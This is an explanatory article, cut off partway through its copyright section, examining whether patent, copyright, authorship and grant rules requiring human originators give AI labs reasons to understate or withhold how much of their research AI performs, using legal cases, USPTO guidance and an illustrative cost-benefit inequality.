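# Whether human-attribution rules push AI labs to hide how much of their research is automated

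## The question and the argument, premise by premise

In November 2025 the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) issued guidance on AI-assisted inventions and kept the rule that only a human can be an inventor. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, wrote on LinkedIn that he suspected applicants "will lie about who made AI-generated inventions". He thought the office would let them, but that the patents would be in trouble if their owners enforced them in court, according to PCMag's *US Patent Office* (2025).

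Lemley was writing about patent applicants in general, but his prediction matters especially for the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, because they use those systems in their own research, and governments and independent researchers want to know how much of that research still depends on people. Patent law is one of several fields with a *human-attribution rule*, meaning a law, policy or norm that grants a right or credit only where a human originated the work. If such rules give AI labs a reason to describe their AI's work as their staff's, the public record will make AI research look less automated than it is.

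### Four kinds of human-attribution rule

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention, usually for twenty years from filing. In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the US appeals court for patent cases held that only a human can be an inventor. Inventorship depends on *conception*, which means forming in the inventor's mind a definite and permanent idea of the complete invention. USPTO (2025) guidance applies that test to work done with AI, based on whether a person could describe the invention in specific detail.

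Copyright protects expression, including computer code, against copying. According to TweakTown's *USPTO says that AI models can't hold patents, only human beings can*, the US Copyright Office holds that an AI model cannot own a copyright and that protection requires a substantial human contribution, and a judge has agreed. For an AI lab, the asset at risk is its software. Copyright arises without an application, so a lab can go for years without stating who wrote its code. The question comes up when the lab registers the copyright or sues.

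Scientific journals allow only people to be listed as authors. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, says in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* that authors should not list an AI as an author, and that anyone who uses AI should disclose which tool they used and for what purpose.

Funders and prize-givers have similar rules. According to *Apply Responsibly* (2025), the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) allows AI some limited help with paperwork. But under the policy that NIH (2025) published in the Federal Register, an application does not count as the applicant's original idea if AI substantially developed it or any section of it. If NIH detects this after an award, it may refer the matter for a misconduct inquiry, disallow costs, or suspend or terminate the grant. The best known prize example is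 the Clay Mathematics Institute's $1 million for each of seven famous mathematical problems. Under its *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), the institute may pay one person, divide the money among several solvers "or their heirs", or pay nobody if it cannot settle who deserves the credit. The rules do not mention AI. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), issued two weeks after the announcement of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the institute held that the principles behind the rules remain valid.

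### AI R&D automation and why outsiders want to see it

*AI R&D automation* means AI systems doing AI research and development work that people used to do. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into finding and ranking ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing the code), running them, and analysing the results. AI can take over a small part of this or all of it. At a workshop in July 2025, an employee of a leading AI company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have built himself. His account appears in *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on the workshop from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

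Toner and colleagues give two reasons for concern. People understand and control research less well as AI does more of it, and faster progress leaves governments and the public less time to notice dangerous capabilities and respond. Participants disagreed widely about how likely a runaway acceleration is but broadly agreed that it is possible. Toner and colleagues warn that it could happen secretly inside companies, with few visible effects until late. Several companies' safety policies include automated AI research as a *safety threshold*, a level of capability or research speed-up at which a lab's own policy requires stronger safeguards.

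Outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Toner and colleagues call these releases "patchy" and attribute the gaps to the effort of collecting the information, its commercial sensitivity, and the temptation to share whatever supports a story that attracts investors. Their list does not include patents, copyright or authorship, but this omission proves little because the workshop was not about intellectual property. Still, the motives they list would lead labs to stay quiet or boast anyway, so the argument holds only if human-attribution rules add something to them.

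### What counts as understatement

An *understatement* is an account that makes the AI's part in a piece of work seem smaller than it was, by false statement or by omission. *Withholding* means not publishing or filing the work, so that no account of its origin exists. Human-attribution rules could in principle cause either. A lab whose AI conceived an invention might name an engineer as the inventor, or it might decide that an honest application would fail and keep the invention as a trade secret. Labs would withhold some work for commercial reasons even without these rules, so a lab's silence about unpublished work is weak evidence for Lemley's worry.

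A ban on naming AI as an author is also different from a duty to declare its use. A paper that follows the ICMJE text lists only human authors even if a model did most of the analysis, but it can still be honest because it declares what the model did. Authors understate AI's role when they omit the declaration or declare too little. Researchers can roughly measure this by the *disclosure rate*, the share of works made with AI whose authors say so. US patent rules ban naming AI as an inventor but don't routinely require applicants to declare its use.

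The last distinction is between *item-level records* and *aggregate reports*. An item-level record is a statement of who made one thing, such as a patent's inventor list, a paper's byline or a code commit (a logged change to a program). An aggregate report is a lab's statement about its work as a whole, such as a figure for the share of its code that AI wrote.

Google's patents and public announcements can give very different impressions of how much AI contributes to its research. In May 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) announced that AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that devises algorithms, had made the company's data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the models that AlphaEvolve runs on. Google has since put AI's share of its new code at 50%, a figure that Chan and colleagues cite. Yet Google must name only people as inventors to get a US patent, because the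 USPTO tells examiners to reject every claim in an application that lists an AI system as an inventor. The patents therefore show no AI inventors, even though the announcements suggest that AI does a great deal of the work. The patents and announcements can both be accurate if Google's engineers conceived each patented invention and used AlphaEvolve as a tool.

### The five premises

The argument that human-attribution rules lead labs to understate automation, and that outsiders are worse informed as a result, needs five premises.

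1. The benefit (a patent, copyright, byline, grant or prize) depends on a human originator.
2. For some of a lab's work, a true account of what the AI did would endanger the benefit.
3. Nobody is likely to catch or punish an understatement.
4. The benefit is worth more to the lab than what it gains by advertising automation.
5. Outsiders rely on the records that understatement distorts.

The rules described above support premise 1, though unevenly. NIH will not consider an application that AI substantially developed, even if the applicant discloses this. Medical journals that follow the ICMJE text ask for human authors and a declaration of AI use, and authors who provide both face no penalty under that text for disclosing it.

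Patent lawyers disagree about premise 2. The USPTO treats AI systems as instruments that human inventors use, like laboratory equipment and software, and a person who conceives an invention with an instrument can safely say so. Inventions that no person fully conceived are harder. The USPTO's 2024 *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, which was replaced in 2025, accepted that an AI system "may perform acts that, if performed by a human, could constitute inventorship". *AI Is Inventing Molecules*, an article from the US patent law firm Sterne Kessler, accepts the comparison with laboratory equipment where AI merely verifies a result, but rejects it where AI supplies the molecular structure or the method that completes the idea. The article considers an applicant in the second position trapped. Legal argument cannot settle how many of an AI lab's own inventions are of this kind.

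On premise 3, Crouch (2025), in *USPTO's "Don't Ask, Don't Tell" Policy*, takes a position close to Lemley's. He argues that the office now presumes human inventorship so long as any natural person near the invention will sign the inventor's oath, and that "someone will always be willing to step forward". Rich and Borella (2025) see less of a change, because the office also presumed under the 2024 guidance that the named inventors were the true ones. Their point weakens Crouch's account of the new policy, but it doesn't show that examiners check. If the presumption is older than the 2025 guidance, the opportunity to hide AI's role also existed before then.

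Premise 4 looks doubtful from the start because labs eagerly publicise what their systems do. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents, directed by its mathematicians, had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems (Quanta Magazine, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). It also said that it did not intend to seek the prize (TVP World, *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*). OpenAI thus publicised the AI's role and passed up a reward meant for humans. But a million dollars is little money to OpenAI, and the case is a poor guide to how it would describe the origin of a patent protecting one of its main products.

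Premise 5 is about harm, and it can fail even if the other four hold. Chan and colleagues propose that companies and outsiders track automation through measures such as researcher headcount, how researchers spend their time, how companies divide their computing power, and the share of R&D spending that goes to capital. A false inventor list would not change any of these. Toner and colleagues suggest tracking something closer to credit, the fraction of improvements for which AI "would deserve first authorship". But that requires judging who did the work, and bylines can't show whether AI did it because journals exclude AI from them.

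### The incentive condition

The first four premises trade off against one another, and an inequality makes the trade explicit. It is this reference's own device and comes from no source. Understating pays when

r·B > c·L + A

where r is the added risk of losing the benefit through candour, B the value of the benefit, c the chance of discovery, L the loss on discovery, and A the value of announcing automation.

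Let p be the chance that the lab loses the benefit whatever it says about AI. A candid lab can expect (1 − p − r)·B + A, and a lab that understates can expect (1 − p)·B − c·L. Understating has the higher expected value when the second expression exceeds the first, which simplifies to the condition above. Suppose a patent is worth $10 million, candour adds 30% to the risk of losing it, and crediting the AI brings $1 million of publicity. Suppose also that understating has a 5% chance of being discovered, which would lose the lab $12 million. The left side is then $3 million and the right side $1.6 million, so the lab does better by understating. If the publicity were worth $3 million instead, the right side would be $3.6 million and the lab would do better by being candid.

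Premise 2 concerns the risk r. It is close to zero where people conceived the invention and a model only checked it, and it may be large where the model supplied the idea. The law of conception affects r for patents, the treatment of model-written code affects it for copyright, and journals' policies affect it for papers. B varies just as much, since a byline may matter a good deal to a researcher and hardly at all to the company. The leak of source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is relevant to how much a lab has at stake in copyright.

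For a patent, c combines the chance that somebody contests it with the chance that the contest reveals how the invention arose. Most patents never reach court, so c is low on average but higher for valuable patents. Little case law exists for estimating it. US courts had not yet considered when a person can patent an invention conceived with AI's help, according to a Reuters report quoted in ETCentric's *Patent Office Updates Guidelines for Inventions Created by AI*. For papers, disclosure rates indirectly indicate how safe authors feel saying nothing. To illustrate L, Sterne Kessler points to a recent case, *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties*, in which failure to add a missing human co-inventor invalidated a patent. L can also exceed the benefit, as when a scientist loses a grant and also faces a misconduct inquiry.

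A is the net of the benefits and drawbacks of disclosure. Disclosing automation can appeal to investors, customers and recruits, and labs do publish such information. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that Anthropic has reported figures on its contributors' productivity and on the role of AI in its development work. One drawback is the *disclosure penalty*, the loss of trust or esteem that follows from admitting AI use, which psychologists and others have tested by experiment. A safety threshold can also lower A, since a lab that reports a large speed-up may then have to adopt costly safeguards. If these drawbacks push A below zero, a lab can benefit from understating its automation even when r is zero, for reasons unrelated to human-attribution rules. A low disclosure rate is therefore not enough to show that the rules cause labs to understate;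 that would take evidence that r·B made the difference.

The terms also vary between records. A statement that AI writes half of a company's code endangers no particular patent and reaches a large audience, so r is small and A is large. For an inventor list, r is large and A is small. The condition therefore predicts that labs will understate automation in item-level records, if anywhere, while their aggregate reports are frank or even inflated. The two kinds of record are not quite independent, because a rival contesting one of Google's patents could cite the company's publicity for AlphaEvolve as a ground for asking what the named inventors contributed, which would raise c.

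This argument treats a lab as a single decision-maker, which it is not. An engineer, rather than the company, signs the inventor's oath, and a wilfully false statement in it is a federal crime. The engineer may also want the credit or be unwilling to lie, and the inequality has no term for either motive.

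## Patents: what happens when an AI conceived the invention

An engineer who signs a US inventor's oath states that they believe they are the original inventor, or one of several. If an AI did much of the work, whether the engineer can honestly sign depends on the doctrine of conception, which US courts developed in disputes between people.

### Conception and *Thaler v. Vidal*

A patent ends with numbered claims, each listing the elements of something that others may not make, use or sell without permission. To conceive a claimed invention, a person must have all those elements in mind clearly enough that someone with ordinary skill could build it without extensive research. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) uses this standard from older case law, under which "a general goal or research plan" is not enough.

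Drug cases distinguish conceiving an invention from confirming that it works. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr* (1994), the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, held that a company's scientists had conceived the use of the drug AZT against HIV before anyone knew whether it worked in patients. NIH researchers who later confirmed the drug's effect in a model system were not inventors. In *MacMillan v. Moffett* (1970), MacMillan was the first to confirm that a compound was active, but Moffett remained the inventor because he had already conceived its structure. The result was different in *Bergendahl v. Sasai* (2016), where nobody had conceived an active compound beforehand, and the USPTO's appeal board credited the researcher who picked out the active structure from several. An earlier board held in *Ex parte Smernoff* (1982) that a person who merely proposes a problem is not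 necessarily an inventor.

Several people can be joint inventors. Each must contribute significantly to the invention, in a way that matters when measured against the whole, and must do more than explain known science to the real inventors. Patent lawyers call these conditions the *Pannu* factors, after a 1998 case. Contributing to a single claim is enough to make someone a joint inventor.

In July 2019, Stephen Thaler applied for two US patents that listed DABUS, an AI system he had developed, as the sole inventor. He maintained that he had contributed nothing to the conception. The USPTO refused the applications, and the Federal Circuit upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) without considering DABUS's capabilities. The court reasoned that the Patent Act defines an inventor as an "individual", which in statutes ordinarily means a human being, and that nothing in the Act suggested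 another meaning. Thaler also argued that patents on AI inventions would encourage public disclosure, but the court dismissed this as speculative. It left open whether a person who invents with an AI's help can get a patent.

Thaler's case shows that an applicant can miss out on patents by being completely candid. He said that no human had a part in the inventions, and he got no US patents on them. If he had named himself as the inventor, the patent office would probably have presumed that he was.

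### The 2024 and 2025 guidance

The USPTO has since given two different answers to the question the court left open. In February 2024 it extended the *Pannu* factors from human partnerships to a person working with an AI. Every claim needed a significant contribution from at least one human. Presenting a problem to an AI might not be enough, but designing a prompt to draw out a particular solution could be. A person who merely recognised the value of an AI's output did not necessarily qualify, but could by improving the output significantly or, in some cases, by running a successful experiment with it.

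Under the office's principles, a person who designs or trains an AI system with a specific problem in mind could be an inventor of what it produces, but merely owning or overseeing the system does not make someone an inventor. Engineers who train a general-purpose model would struggle to qualify as inventors of everything it later devises, because they had no specific problem in mind.

Under the 2024 guidance, examiners were also to evaluate the application file and outside evidence, and to reject any claim if these indicated that no human had contributed significantly to it. Examiners with reasonable doubts could demand information from the applicant.

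The guidance of November 2025 rescinded all of this. The law firm Jones Day's *USPTO Revises Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship* (2025) connects the change to President Trump's executive order telling agencies to review his predecessor's AI policies, and describes a "pro-patent, pro-AI landscape". The USPTO now applies the *Pannu* factors only to joint inventorship among humans. An AI is not a person, so one person working with an AI raises no question of joint inventorship. The USPTO treats AI systems as tools even though they can "generate ideas".

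This made the test harder for a lone inventor to pass, but the office is now less likely to apply it. In 2024 the person needed to contribute significantly to each claim, and the AI could supply the rest. Since November 2025 the person must have conceived the invention under the traditional standard, which means knowing every element of the claim. However, the office kept its presumption in favour of the named inventors and dropped the instruction to look for evidence against it. Donner (2025), in *Patent Office Scraps Prior AI-Assisted Inventorship Guidance With New Guidance*, takes this to mean that examiners should not look harder at an application merely because AI was involved.

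Neither version allows a patent on an invention that no human conceived. In *USPTO Issues New Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions*, AIPPI, an international association of intellectual property specialists, contrasts the US position with its own resolution. Under that resolution, an invention made using AI could qualify for a patent even if no human contributed enough to be named as an inventor, as long as the applicant was a person or company.

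### What applicants still have to reveal

US applicants do not routinely have to declare AI use, but the duty of candour in Rule 56, a federal regulation, requires everyone involved in filing and pursuing an application to tell the USPTO what they know that is material to patentability. This includes information that would establish a case for rejecting a claim. In 2024 the USPTO gave the example of evidence that a named inventor's supposed contribution came from an AI system, but added that applicants "rarely need to submit information regarding inventorship". Lawyers at Sheppard Mullin found this ambivalent, and wrote in the National Law Review's *AI-Assisted Inventions* that it was too early to say for certain whether applicants had to disclose an AI's contribution.

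In 2025 the USPTO rescinded the guidance containing the example and did not mention the duty of disclosure. Rule 56, which imposes that duty, remained in force. *USPTO Reverses Course* (Poland, 2025) concludes that applicants should still disclose facts that may show a named human did not conceive the invention.

The duty to disclose is weak in practice because applicants decide what it covers. If a lab's lawyers conclude that an engineer conceived the invention, they have nothing to report, and the examiner never learns what the model did. Deliberately withholding material information can make a patent unenforceable, but since 2011 the Federal Circuit has required challengers to prove specific intent to deceive the patent office. A lawyer who relied in good faith on the analogy between AI and a tool would have a strong defence.

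Law firms advise clients on how to describe AI's role. Morgan Lewis' *USPTO Issues Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) recommends documenting human contributions and not naming AI systems in application materials, which may mean only that applicants should not list them as inventors. Donner more explicitly tells drafters to avoid describing AI as the "decision-maker", to build "a strong conception narrative" around human insight, and to train inventors in how to discuss their use of AI. Applicants can follow this advice without saying anything false, but it still pushes them to describe a smaller role for AI. The advice shows that patent lawyers see a benefit in doing so, but not that any AI lab has misdescribed an invention.

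### Who conceived what: four cases from biology

Four recent results show how the conception standard works when an AI does a large share of the research. The published accounts omit much of the evidence a court would want, including testimony from the scientists, so they are not enough to determine who the legal inventors are.

The human claim to inventorship is strongest in a case of drug repurposing. In 2025 Melanie Mumau and colleagues identified tumour necrosis factor (TNF), a protein that drives inflammation, as a possible target in idiopathic multicentric Castleman's disease, a rare immune disorder. In parallel, an AI system estimated how likely each approved drug was to treat each disease, and ranked adalimumab highest for this one. A patient with treatment-resistant disease took the drug and went into long-term remission. A patent would claim the use of adalimumab against the disease.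 The AI picked the drug, but adalimumab is a well-known TNF blocker, so a specialist who had settled on TNF as the target would soon have thought of it. Admitting that an AI ranked the drugs would probably add little risk to the patent, unless records showed that the scientists considered TNF blockers only after they saw the ranking.

An antibiotic that Aarti Krishnan and colleagues reported in the same year is harder to fit to the doctrine. Their generative models designed nearly 30 million candidate molecules without starting from chemical fragments chosen in advance. After filtering the candidates against set criteria, the team synthesized and tested 22. One, DN1, was potent against the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus*. Conceiving a compound requires knowing its structure, and nobody on the team knew DN1's structure until the model generated it. A patent application that disclosed this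 would let a challenger argue that the people had a research plan and the model supplied the invention.

The team could reply that nobody had conceived DN1 before the tests, because the law does not recognise an AI as capable of conceiving anything. *Bergendahl* also favours the researcher who identifies the active structure, and the USPTO accepted in 2024 that in unpredictable fields a specific chemical compound may not be conceived until an experiment succeeds. A candid filing for DN1 would therefore be risky but not hopeless.

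Insilico Medicine's AI system identified TNIK, an enzyme, as a target for treating idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs. The company's researchers directed the system to search for molecules that would bind to selected regions of TNIK, then synthesised and tested what it proposed. One of the resulting molecules, rentosertib, has reached Phase II trials. Directing the search to particular regions is a real contribution, and it might have been significant enough to make the researchers inventors under the 2024 guidance. The 2025 guidance requires them to have had the complete idea themselves, and the model supplied the molecular structure that completed it. Disclosing the model's role would therefore endanger a patent claim to the molecule more than a narrower claim to a testing method that the researchers had worked out themselves.

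People seem to have contributed even less at Tencent. The company's ORI system reportedly generated sequences for chitinase, an enzyme that breaks down the material of insect shells, and improved them over repeated rounds of synthesis and testing. The final enzyme stayed active at about 85°C, far hotter than natural versions can tolerate. If the researchers contributed only the goal of a heat-resistant enzyme, they conceived none of the sequences, and an applicant who disclosed this could lose every patent claim to them. The engineers who built ORI might have the best case for being named as inventors, if they designed it with this problem in mind.

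### An AI lab's one-line goal

AI labs can automate their own research even more fully, because the experiments run on computers. Suppose an engineer tells a group of AI agents to make training a new model 10% cheaper without losing accuracy. The agents propose and test several hundred changes, and after a week they report that a rule for skipping uninformative training examples achieves the goal. The engineer reads the report, reruns the main experiment and adopts the rule.

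A patent would claim the steps of the rule. The agents devised those steps, and the engineer supplied only a goal, which is not enough to count as conception. The antibiotic researchers' argument also fails here, because the agents ran the experiments that first showed the rule worked. The engineers who trained the agents' underlying model had no specific problem of this kind in mind. An application that candidly described the agents' role would probably put the whole patent at risk.

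The engineer's best argument for being an inventor is that he can now describe the rule in detail, since the USPTO treats the ability to describe an invention with particularity as central to conception. But he could also describe a colleague's idea in detail after reading the colleague's notes, and that would not make him its inventor. His position is stronger if he adds to the rule. If he sees that it should become stricter as training proceeds, he has contributed to a narrower claim that includes this step, though not to the agents' broader claim.

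The wording of an instruction to a model can affect whether the person who wrote it counts as the inventor. *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026), an article from the Taiwanese news outlet 商傳媒, reports advice on this from the law firm Nixon Peabody. An inventor who gives a model genetic data from particular cancer patients and tells it to find genes that meet specific conditions can later show that the model was following human instructions. One who asks it to find possible treatments in all cancer gene data has to show creative selection or testing afterwards. By the same reasoning, an engineer who wrote out the skipping rule and had the agents test it would be the inventor, and could safely say that agents had run every experiment.

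### Why the owner cannot add an AI later

Patent owners can usually correct a wrong inventor list, even after the patent issues. Section 256 of the Patent Act lets the USPTO and the courts add an omitted inventor or remove someone wrongly listed. In April 2026, the Federal Circuit ruled in *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties* on what happens when correction is impossible.

Fortress Iron sued Digger Specialties for infringing two patents. During the lawsuit, Digger identified two people not named on them, and Fortress agreed that both were co-inventors. According to IP Update's *Where's Waldo?* (2026), Fortress added one of them, Lin, but could not find the other, Huang, who had left his employer years earlier. A court can correct a patent only after notice to all "parties concerned", which Fortress argued meant people with an economic interest at stake. Steptoe's *Federal Circuit Holds AIA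 Patents Invalid for Incorrect Inventorship* explains that the court rejected both that reading and the argument that a patent need not list all its inventors, so the patents were invalid.

Fortress Iron later found Huang and asked the USPTO to add him, according to its *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* (2026). Fed Circuit Blog's *Recent En Banc Activity* (2026) reports that the Federal Circuit denied the petition.

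An AI cannot turn up later as Huang did. *Who Invented That?* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, considers a patent that names human inventors, but litigation reveals that an AI conceived the whole invention. The firm sees no permissible inventor to substitute and no way to save the patent. Volpe Koenig's *If AI Can Be Rightfully Named as a Joint Inventor* extends the *Fortress* rule to AI by reasoning that any true inventor, "person or entity", must be named on the patent.

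Volpe Koenig's extension is open to question because Congress limited the word "inventor" to individuals, so a patent that leaves out an AI has not, strictly speaking, omitted an inventor. A challenger would have a stronger argument that neither the named engineer nor anyone else conceived the claimed invention. In 2024, the USPTO told applicants to cancel or amend any claim to which no human had contributed significantly, because inventorship could not be corrected.

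According to 商傳媒, Nixon Peabody reads *Fortress* as a warning that a single claim without a human inventor could be a "poison pill" for the entire patent, including claims that people did conceive. An AI lab could reduce this risk by filing separate patents on the parts its engineers devised.

### Model logs as evidence

Digger had a strong motive to look for missing inventors, because finding them defeated the lawsuit. Anyone accused of infringing an AI lab's patent would have the same motive and better records to search. In US litigation, each side can demand relevant documents from the other through discovery. Donner tells litigators to expect demands for AI model logs, test outputs and internal records of AI's role. He also advises questioning inventors under oath about how far they directed, selected and modified what the AI produced.

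Two engineers who work out an idea at a whiteboard may leave no record of who thought of what. A coding agent can leave a dated transcript showing the engineer's instruction, the agent's proposals and when the successful method first appeared. In the hypothetical training case, the transcript would begin with the one-line goal. A transcript would be just as useful to an engineer who had conceived the method, because the instruction would contain it.

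IPWatchdog's *Correcting the Uncorrectable* (2026) describes AI-assisted projects whose records show plenty of human activity but do not establish which person conceived the claimed invention. The owner then cannot tell whom to name as inventor on the patent, even if everyone is honest.

Nixon Peabody recommends that companies ask inventors whether they used AI and, if so, collect the prompts. A lab that does this to document human contributions will know much more about the AI's role than its patents reveal, and it will have created evidence that a court can order it to produce.

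### What candour, understatement and secrecy are worth

The incentive condition, r·B > c·L + A, shows how these risks combine. The numbers here are invented. A patent on a training method is worth $20 million to a lab and has a 10% chance of failing for reasons unrelated to AI. Crediting the AI in the application is worth only $0.2 million in publicity, since few people read patents. The patent has a 3% chance of reaching litigation, where logs would have a 60% chance of exposing an understatement of the AI's role, so c is 0.018. Exposure would cost the lab $25 million in legal costs and the lost patent. The method is worth $15 million if the lab keeps it secret instead of filing.

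| Who supplied the method | r | Candid patent ($m) | Understated patent ($m) | Trade secret ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer specified it and agents tested it | 0.005 | 18.1 | 18.0 | 15.0 |
| The engineer set constraints and agents completed it | 0.2 | 14.2 | 17.55 | 15.0 |
| The engineer gave a one-line goal | 0.8 | 2.2 | 17.55 | 15.0 |

Where the engineer specified the method, L is zero and the lab loses nothing by being candid, because revealing that agents did the testing would not harm the patent. Where the agents completed the method, understating their role pays best. It beats candour by $3.35 million when the engineer set constraints and by $15.35 million when he gave only a goal.

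These results depend heavily on how likely a lawsuit is. If the chance of litigation rises above 20%, the expected cost of exposure exceeds $3 million, and secrecy becomes more valuable than a patent that understates AI's role. Understating that role is therefore riskiest in the patents a lab most expects to enforce. If a lab's engineers refuse to sign a doubtful oath, the lab must either disclose AI's role or keep the method secret, and with these numbers it chooses secrecy whenever the agents completed the method.

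Buyers and investors could also reduce the benefit of understating AI's role in an invention, even before anyone goes to court. Atamewan (2026), in *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build*, argues that uncertainty about attribution is a distinct risk that should lower the valuation of AI-assisted inventions. A buyer who followed this advice would pay less for a patent whose owner could not show who conceived the invention.

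### How far the tool analogy protects a candid applicant

Many applicants could avoid these risks by relying on the USPTO's position that AI is a tool like any other. Under that position, a lab can write in its application that agents helped to find the method, and the examiner has no reason to reject it for that reason. Donner suggests that patent owners also cite the position in court to argue that AI is no different from standard computational tools. The USPTO bases this position on old precedents under which inventors may "use the services, ideas, and aid of others". In the 19th century the Supreme Court held that Samuel Morse was still an inventor even though he had sought information from the best sources when he developed the telegraph.

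Morse, however, used what he learned to make an invention of his own. A person who receives a complete invention from someone else is not its inventor, and the precedents about advice and assistance do not change that. The USPTO's analogy has the same limit. It describes AI as a tool of "the human inventor who conceived the claimed invention", so it applies only if a human conceived the invention, and calling the AI a tool does not establish that. The analogy also does not bind the courts, and according to 商傳媒, judges had not taken a position on it by November 2026.

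The tool analogy therefore makes it safe for labs to be honest about much AI-assisted research, but it protects them least where they have automated the most. Courts could close this gap by holding that a person who studies an AI's output, understands it and adopts it has conceived the invention. The statute gives this reading some support, since it defines an inventor as someone who "invented or discovered" the subject matter, and picking a working method out of a model's output is arguably a discovery. Then r would fall close to zero even for the one-line goal, and labs would have little reason to understate their automation. The main objection is that the same principle would let people patent ideas they had learned from colleagues. A court could answer that a colleague has rights to protect and an AI has none, but it would then be applying a special rule for AI, and the USPTO says there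 isn't one.

### Germany and other countries

German law shows that a country can require human inventors without penalising applicants who disclose an AI's role. In June 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on Thaler's German application for a DABUS invention. The court held that only a human can be an inventor, but accepted a form on which Thaler named himself as the inventor and added that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. Because the addition had no legal effect, the patent office could not refuse the application over it. The court did not accept a version that named Thaler as the inventor but stated in the description that an AI had created the invention.

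The German judges required only that a person had substantially influenced the result, which is easier to show than conception of every element. Mistakes about inventorship also have milder consequences, because naming the wrong inventor is not itself a ground for revoking a German patent. Both r and L in the incentive condition are therefore small. A German applicant who had merely prompted an AI could disclose this and still expect to keep the patent, so he would gain little by hiding it.

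The UK Supreme Court also rejected DABUS as an inventor, in December 2023. It said the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and described DABUS as a highly sophisticated tool. That approach resembles the USPTO's current position and likewise rewards applicants for claiming a larger human role. *Mapping the global borderlines of AI-assisted inventions* (Singh, Sareen and Joshi, 2026) reports that the EU and India also require human inventors. South Africa granted Thaler patents with DABUS as the inventor. The Federal Circuit noted this but found it irrelevant to US law.

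These differences can produce conflicting records of the same invention. An applicant who files abroad first can often use that filing date in the United States. If the foreign application names a person and an AI as joint inventors, the USPTO tells the applicant to list only the person on the US form. The applicant hasn't deceived anyone, but a researcher who looked only at US patents would find no sign of the AI.

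### Whether AI labs need patents

The biology cases come from an industry that depends on patents. Competitors can copy a drug once it is on sale, and its maker must tell regulators what it contains. An AI lab can keep a training method on its own computers. Rivals generally cannot work out the method from the finished model, and the lab would have trouble proving that a rival was using it. Applying for a patent would make the method public, because the USPTO normally publishes applications after 18 months.

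AI labs still hold patents. Google has patented the transformer, the neural-network design behind most language models. OpenAI pledged in 2024 to use its patents only defensively, as long as others do not bring claims against it or harm it or its users. The pledge reduces B because OpenAI gives up most of the income and market power that a patent can bring. A defensive patent can still deter lawsuits because its owner can threaten to countersue, but only if the patent is likely to survive a challenge. Inventorship therefore matters even to a company that never intends to sue first.

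Trade secret law protects valuable information that a company takes reasonable steps to keep secret, whether a person or an AI came up with it. The company does not have to name an inventor or swear an oath. The law does not stop a rival from discovering the same method independently or, in some cases, working it out from the product. Nixon Peabody nonetheless advises companies to consider secrecy when an invention has no clear human inventor, or to have people improve it until their contributions can support a patent application, according to 商傳媒. It adds that putting secrets into public AI tools can weaken the protection. An AI lab that runs its own models internally avoids that problem.

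For their most automated research, AI labs are therefore more likely to respond to patent law by withholding inventions than by filing false inventor lists. Withholding gives a lab much of the commercial benefit without the risk of perjury or of losing a patent in court. Labs already have commercial reasons for secrecy, so the rule makes a difference only for inventions they would otherwise have patented, such as chip designs that competitors could copy from the product.

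Keeping AI-conceived inventions secret could still mislead outsiders. If labs patent only what their engineers conceived, the published patents will come mostly from the human part of the research. A reader who treated those patents as a fair sample would conclude that people do most of the inventing, even if every inventor list were accurate.

Counting the patents that mention AI assistance would not correct this. An applicant must explain how to make and use the invention, but not how anyone came up with it, so AI may have taken part even if the patent does not mention it. A text search of AI labs' patents would also have to distinguish AI that is the invention from AI that helped devise it, because these patents constantly mention neural networks and language models.

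## Copyright: code written by a model and the Claude Code leak

An AI lab can keep a training method secret instead of patenting it. Copyright is harder to do without, because it stops a competitor who obtains the lab's source code from copying it. A lab gets copyright automatically when its engineers write software, but it may get none when a model writes it.

### *Thaler v. Perlmutter*

Stephen Thaler, who sought patents for inventions by his DABUS system, also brought the leading US copyright case on AI. He applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* and listed another of his AI systems, the Creativity Machine, as its only author. The US Copyright Office refused, and on 18 March 2025 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the refusal. It held that a work must be "authored in the first instance by a human being" (quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v.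 Perlmutter*).

The ruling is narrower than its reputation suggests. Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had created the machine, but the court found that he had waived this argument, according to Bloomberg Law's *Denial of Copyright to AI 'Author' Affirmed by D.C. Circuit* (2025). The court therefore left open whether someone who makes and uses an AI can be the author of its output, as the law firm CLL points out in *Human Intelligence Still Required for Copyright Authorship, Circuit Court Rules*. Thaler told lawyers at Mayer Brown (2026) that he had neither prompted the system nor edited the picture, so his case is a poor guide to whether an engineer who spends a day steering a coding agent is the author of the resulting code.

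The Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2026 and gave no reasons (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). The D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, but the Supreme Court has not endorsed it.

### Prompts, edits and arrangement

In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (January 2025), the U.S. Copyright Office addressed the question the court left open. It concluded that, with current technology, prompts alone do not make a user the author of an AI system's output. Copyright protects the expression of an idea, not the idea itself, and the Office considers prompts to be instructions that convey ideas.

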